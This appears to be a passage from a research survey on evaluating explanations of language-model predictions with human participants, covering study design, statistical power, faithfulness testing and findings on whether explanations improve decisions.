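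If participants answer several items each, the calculation has to allow for differences between people and between items. A common way is to fit

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{match}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 U + \beta_3 M U + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{item}}$$

Here $M$ is 1 for method B and 0 for A, $U$ is 1 for unexpected outputs and 0 for expected ones, and $\beta_3$ measures the interaction. The last two terms account for some people doing better than others and some items being harder. This model uses log odds instead of percentage points. The two scales can lead to different conclusions when scores are close to 100%, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

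Interaction tests need a lot of data. If accuracy is near 50%, a study needs about 390 independent answers per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between two methods. To have the same chance of detecting a ten-point change in that gap between two kinds of item, it needs about 780 answers per method on each kind, which is four times as many in total. Few studies of text explanations have come close to this.

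### Should the test items come with explanations?

Hase and Bansal think participants should not see explanations for the items they are tested on. Participants in three earlier studies did see them. Some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME's display, for example, can include the predicted probability of each class.

González and colleagues object to withholding explanations when testing whether people can predict a model's output. They argue that, unless the task is very easy, no feasible number of examples would teach people to do this without explanations, so people fall back on their beliefs. They also object that participants practise with explanations but take the test without them.

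Hase and Bansal are right about the danger, and the ten-token limit in the 2021 study doesn't remove it. The task was hard, as González and colleagues say, but there is little evidence that Hase and Bansal's students fell back on their beliefs. Before seeing any explanations, the students averaged about 70% in the forward test over text and tabular data. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, so they must have learned something from the 16 examples or shared some of the model's mistakes.

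A test with explanations measures how well people read them, and it is closer to the experience of someone who gets an explanation with every output. A test without explanations measures what people have learned about the model, which matters more to a developer who wants to anticipate the model's behaviour on new texts.

Counterfactual simulation is a reasonable compromise, because people see an explanation of the original text but not of the edited one. Another compromise is to design explanations that don't reveal the answer. In the experiment with hidden peaks, the highlights showed participants where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley. For text, researchers could remove class colours and probabilities, then ask a separate group to guess the output from the highlighted words alone. If that group did as well as people who also saw the text, the test would mostly measure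 how well the words reveal the class.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Few datasets suit this question. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues reviewed 53 that researchers use to study explanations of language models. They looked for tasks with a real application, realistic inputs and enough difficulty that people might want help. A question about what a waiter does at the end of a meal has no real application, and laptop reviews averaging 15 words are too easy. Only 17 datasets met all three conditions, and only four of those also involved more than low risk and had no quality problems.

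The researchers then ran an experiment on one of the four. Participants with legal or administrative training had up to seven minutes to decide whether a claim agreed with a non-disclosure agreement. They could see the model's prediction and confidence, and got feedback after each decision. Some also saw highlights from gradient times input, and others saw the training examples that had most influenced the prediction.

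| Display | Right when the model was right (%) | Right when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 84.2 | 26.9 |
| With highlights | 87.0 | 14.8 |
| With influential examples | 86.3 | 15.4 |

Neither kind of explanation clearly helped, and people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in every condition. The drop in the last column amounts to only about three answers, because each condition had about 220 answers and the model was right about 90% of the time.

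Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues see more promise in sending people only the cases that the model probably got wrong. They estimate that perfect selection would cut the human work on their test set from 123 hours to 14. But the best selection model they tried found only 30% of the errors, and adding highlights made two other models find fewer errors than they did without them.

Newer studies have mostly tested explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either someone's income or whether a student would pass. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, and their effect did not differ significantly between the two tasks (interaction p =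 0.75). However, they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Results were better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten questions each, with an AI that was right on six. Participants' accuracy was 48.5% with the prediction alone, 47.0% with probabilities, 55.5% with explanations from human experts and 72.5% with explanations from ChatGPT-5. The group given ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than the other groups did, but still missed over half of its errors.

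On visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit. They recorded 27 people's own answers, then showed them the AI's answer and finally an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation. A written argument probably helps more with logic questions because readers can check each step against the text. It may help even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, so the LSAT result supports showing people arguments but provides little evidence about faithful explanations.

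People also follow explanations that suggest the wrong answer. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people whether a person or an AI had written a text. For AI-written texts, they were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation suggested an AI author, and 37.3% when it suggested a human one. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, participants said they used written explanations and found them useful, but an explanation of the AI's uncertainty worked no better than one that justified its verdict.

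Some explanations save time. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, found that structured explanations made professional content moderators 7.4% faster, while generic ones had no effect and moderators often ignored them. In *HoT* (2025), highlights that linked a language model's answer to facts in the question helped people check the answer about 15 seconds faster, but also made them more inclined to believe it. Studies that measure speed should therefore also report how often people catch wrong answers.

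### Why test faithfulness separately?

How well people do in a human test depends on both how faithful the explanations are and how well people use them. People may do badly because the method marked the wrong words or because the display was confusing. They may do well because the explanation described the model accurately or because it revealed the answer. A separate faithfulness test helps to tell these cases apart, and it takes little enough effort that researchers can use it to rule out poor methods before recruiting participants.

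The experiment with hidden peaks shows why neither test can replace the other. The researchers knew where each highlight should be and shifted some of them. Participants predicted the AI's answer 69.0% of the time when the highlights were fully correct, 62.5% when they overlapped the right region by 85%, 54.4% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55%. Chance was 50%. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% would count as progress on a faithfulness test, but it made no meaningful difference to people's predictions, so a human test could not have separated those two levels. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct highlights could describe the pattern that the AI used.

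Using faithfulness as a filter could exclude a method that helps people make decisions without describing the model, as the LSAT explanations may have done. The filter makes most sense when explanations are used to find faults or justify outputs, because an unfaithful explanation defeats those purposes. When the aim is better decisions, the results of those decisions should count for more.

The two tests should use the same model. In the 2021 reading-comprehension experiment, for example, the last word of the question was in effect a planted shortcut for the rule-following model. Counting how often each method highlighted that word would help show how much of the vanilla gradient's lead came from better highlights and how much from people's beliefs.
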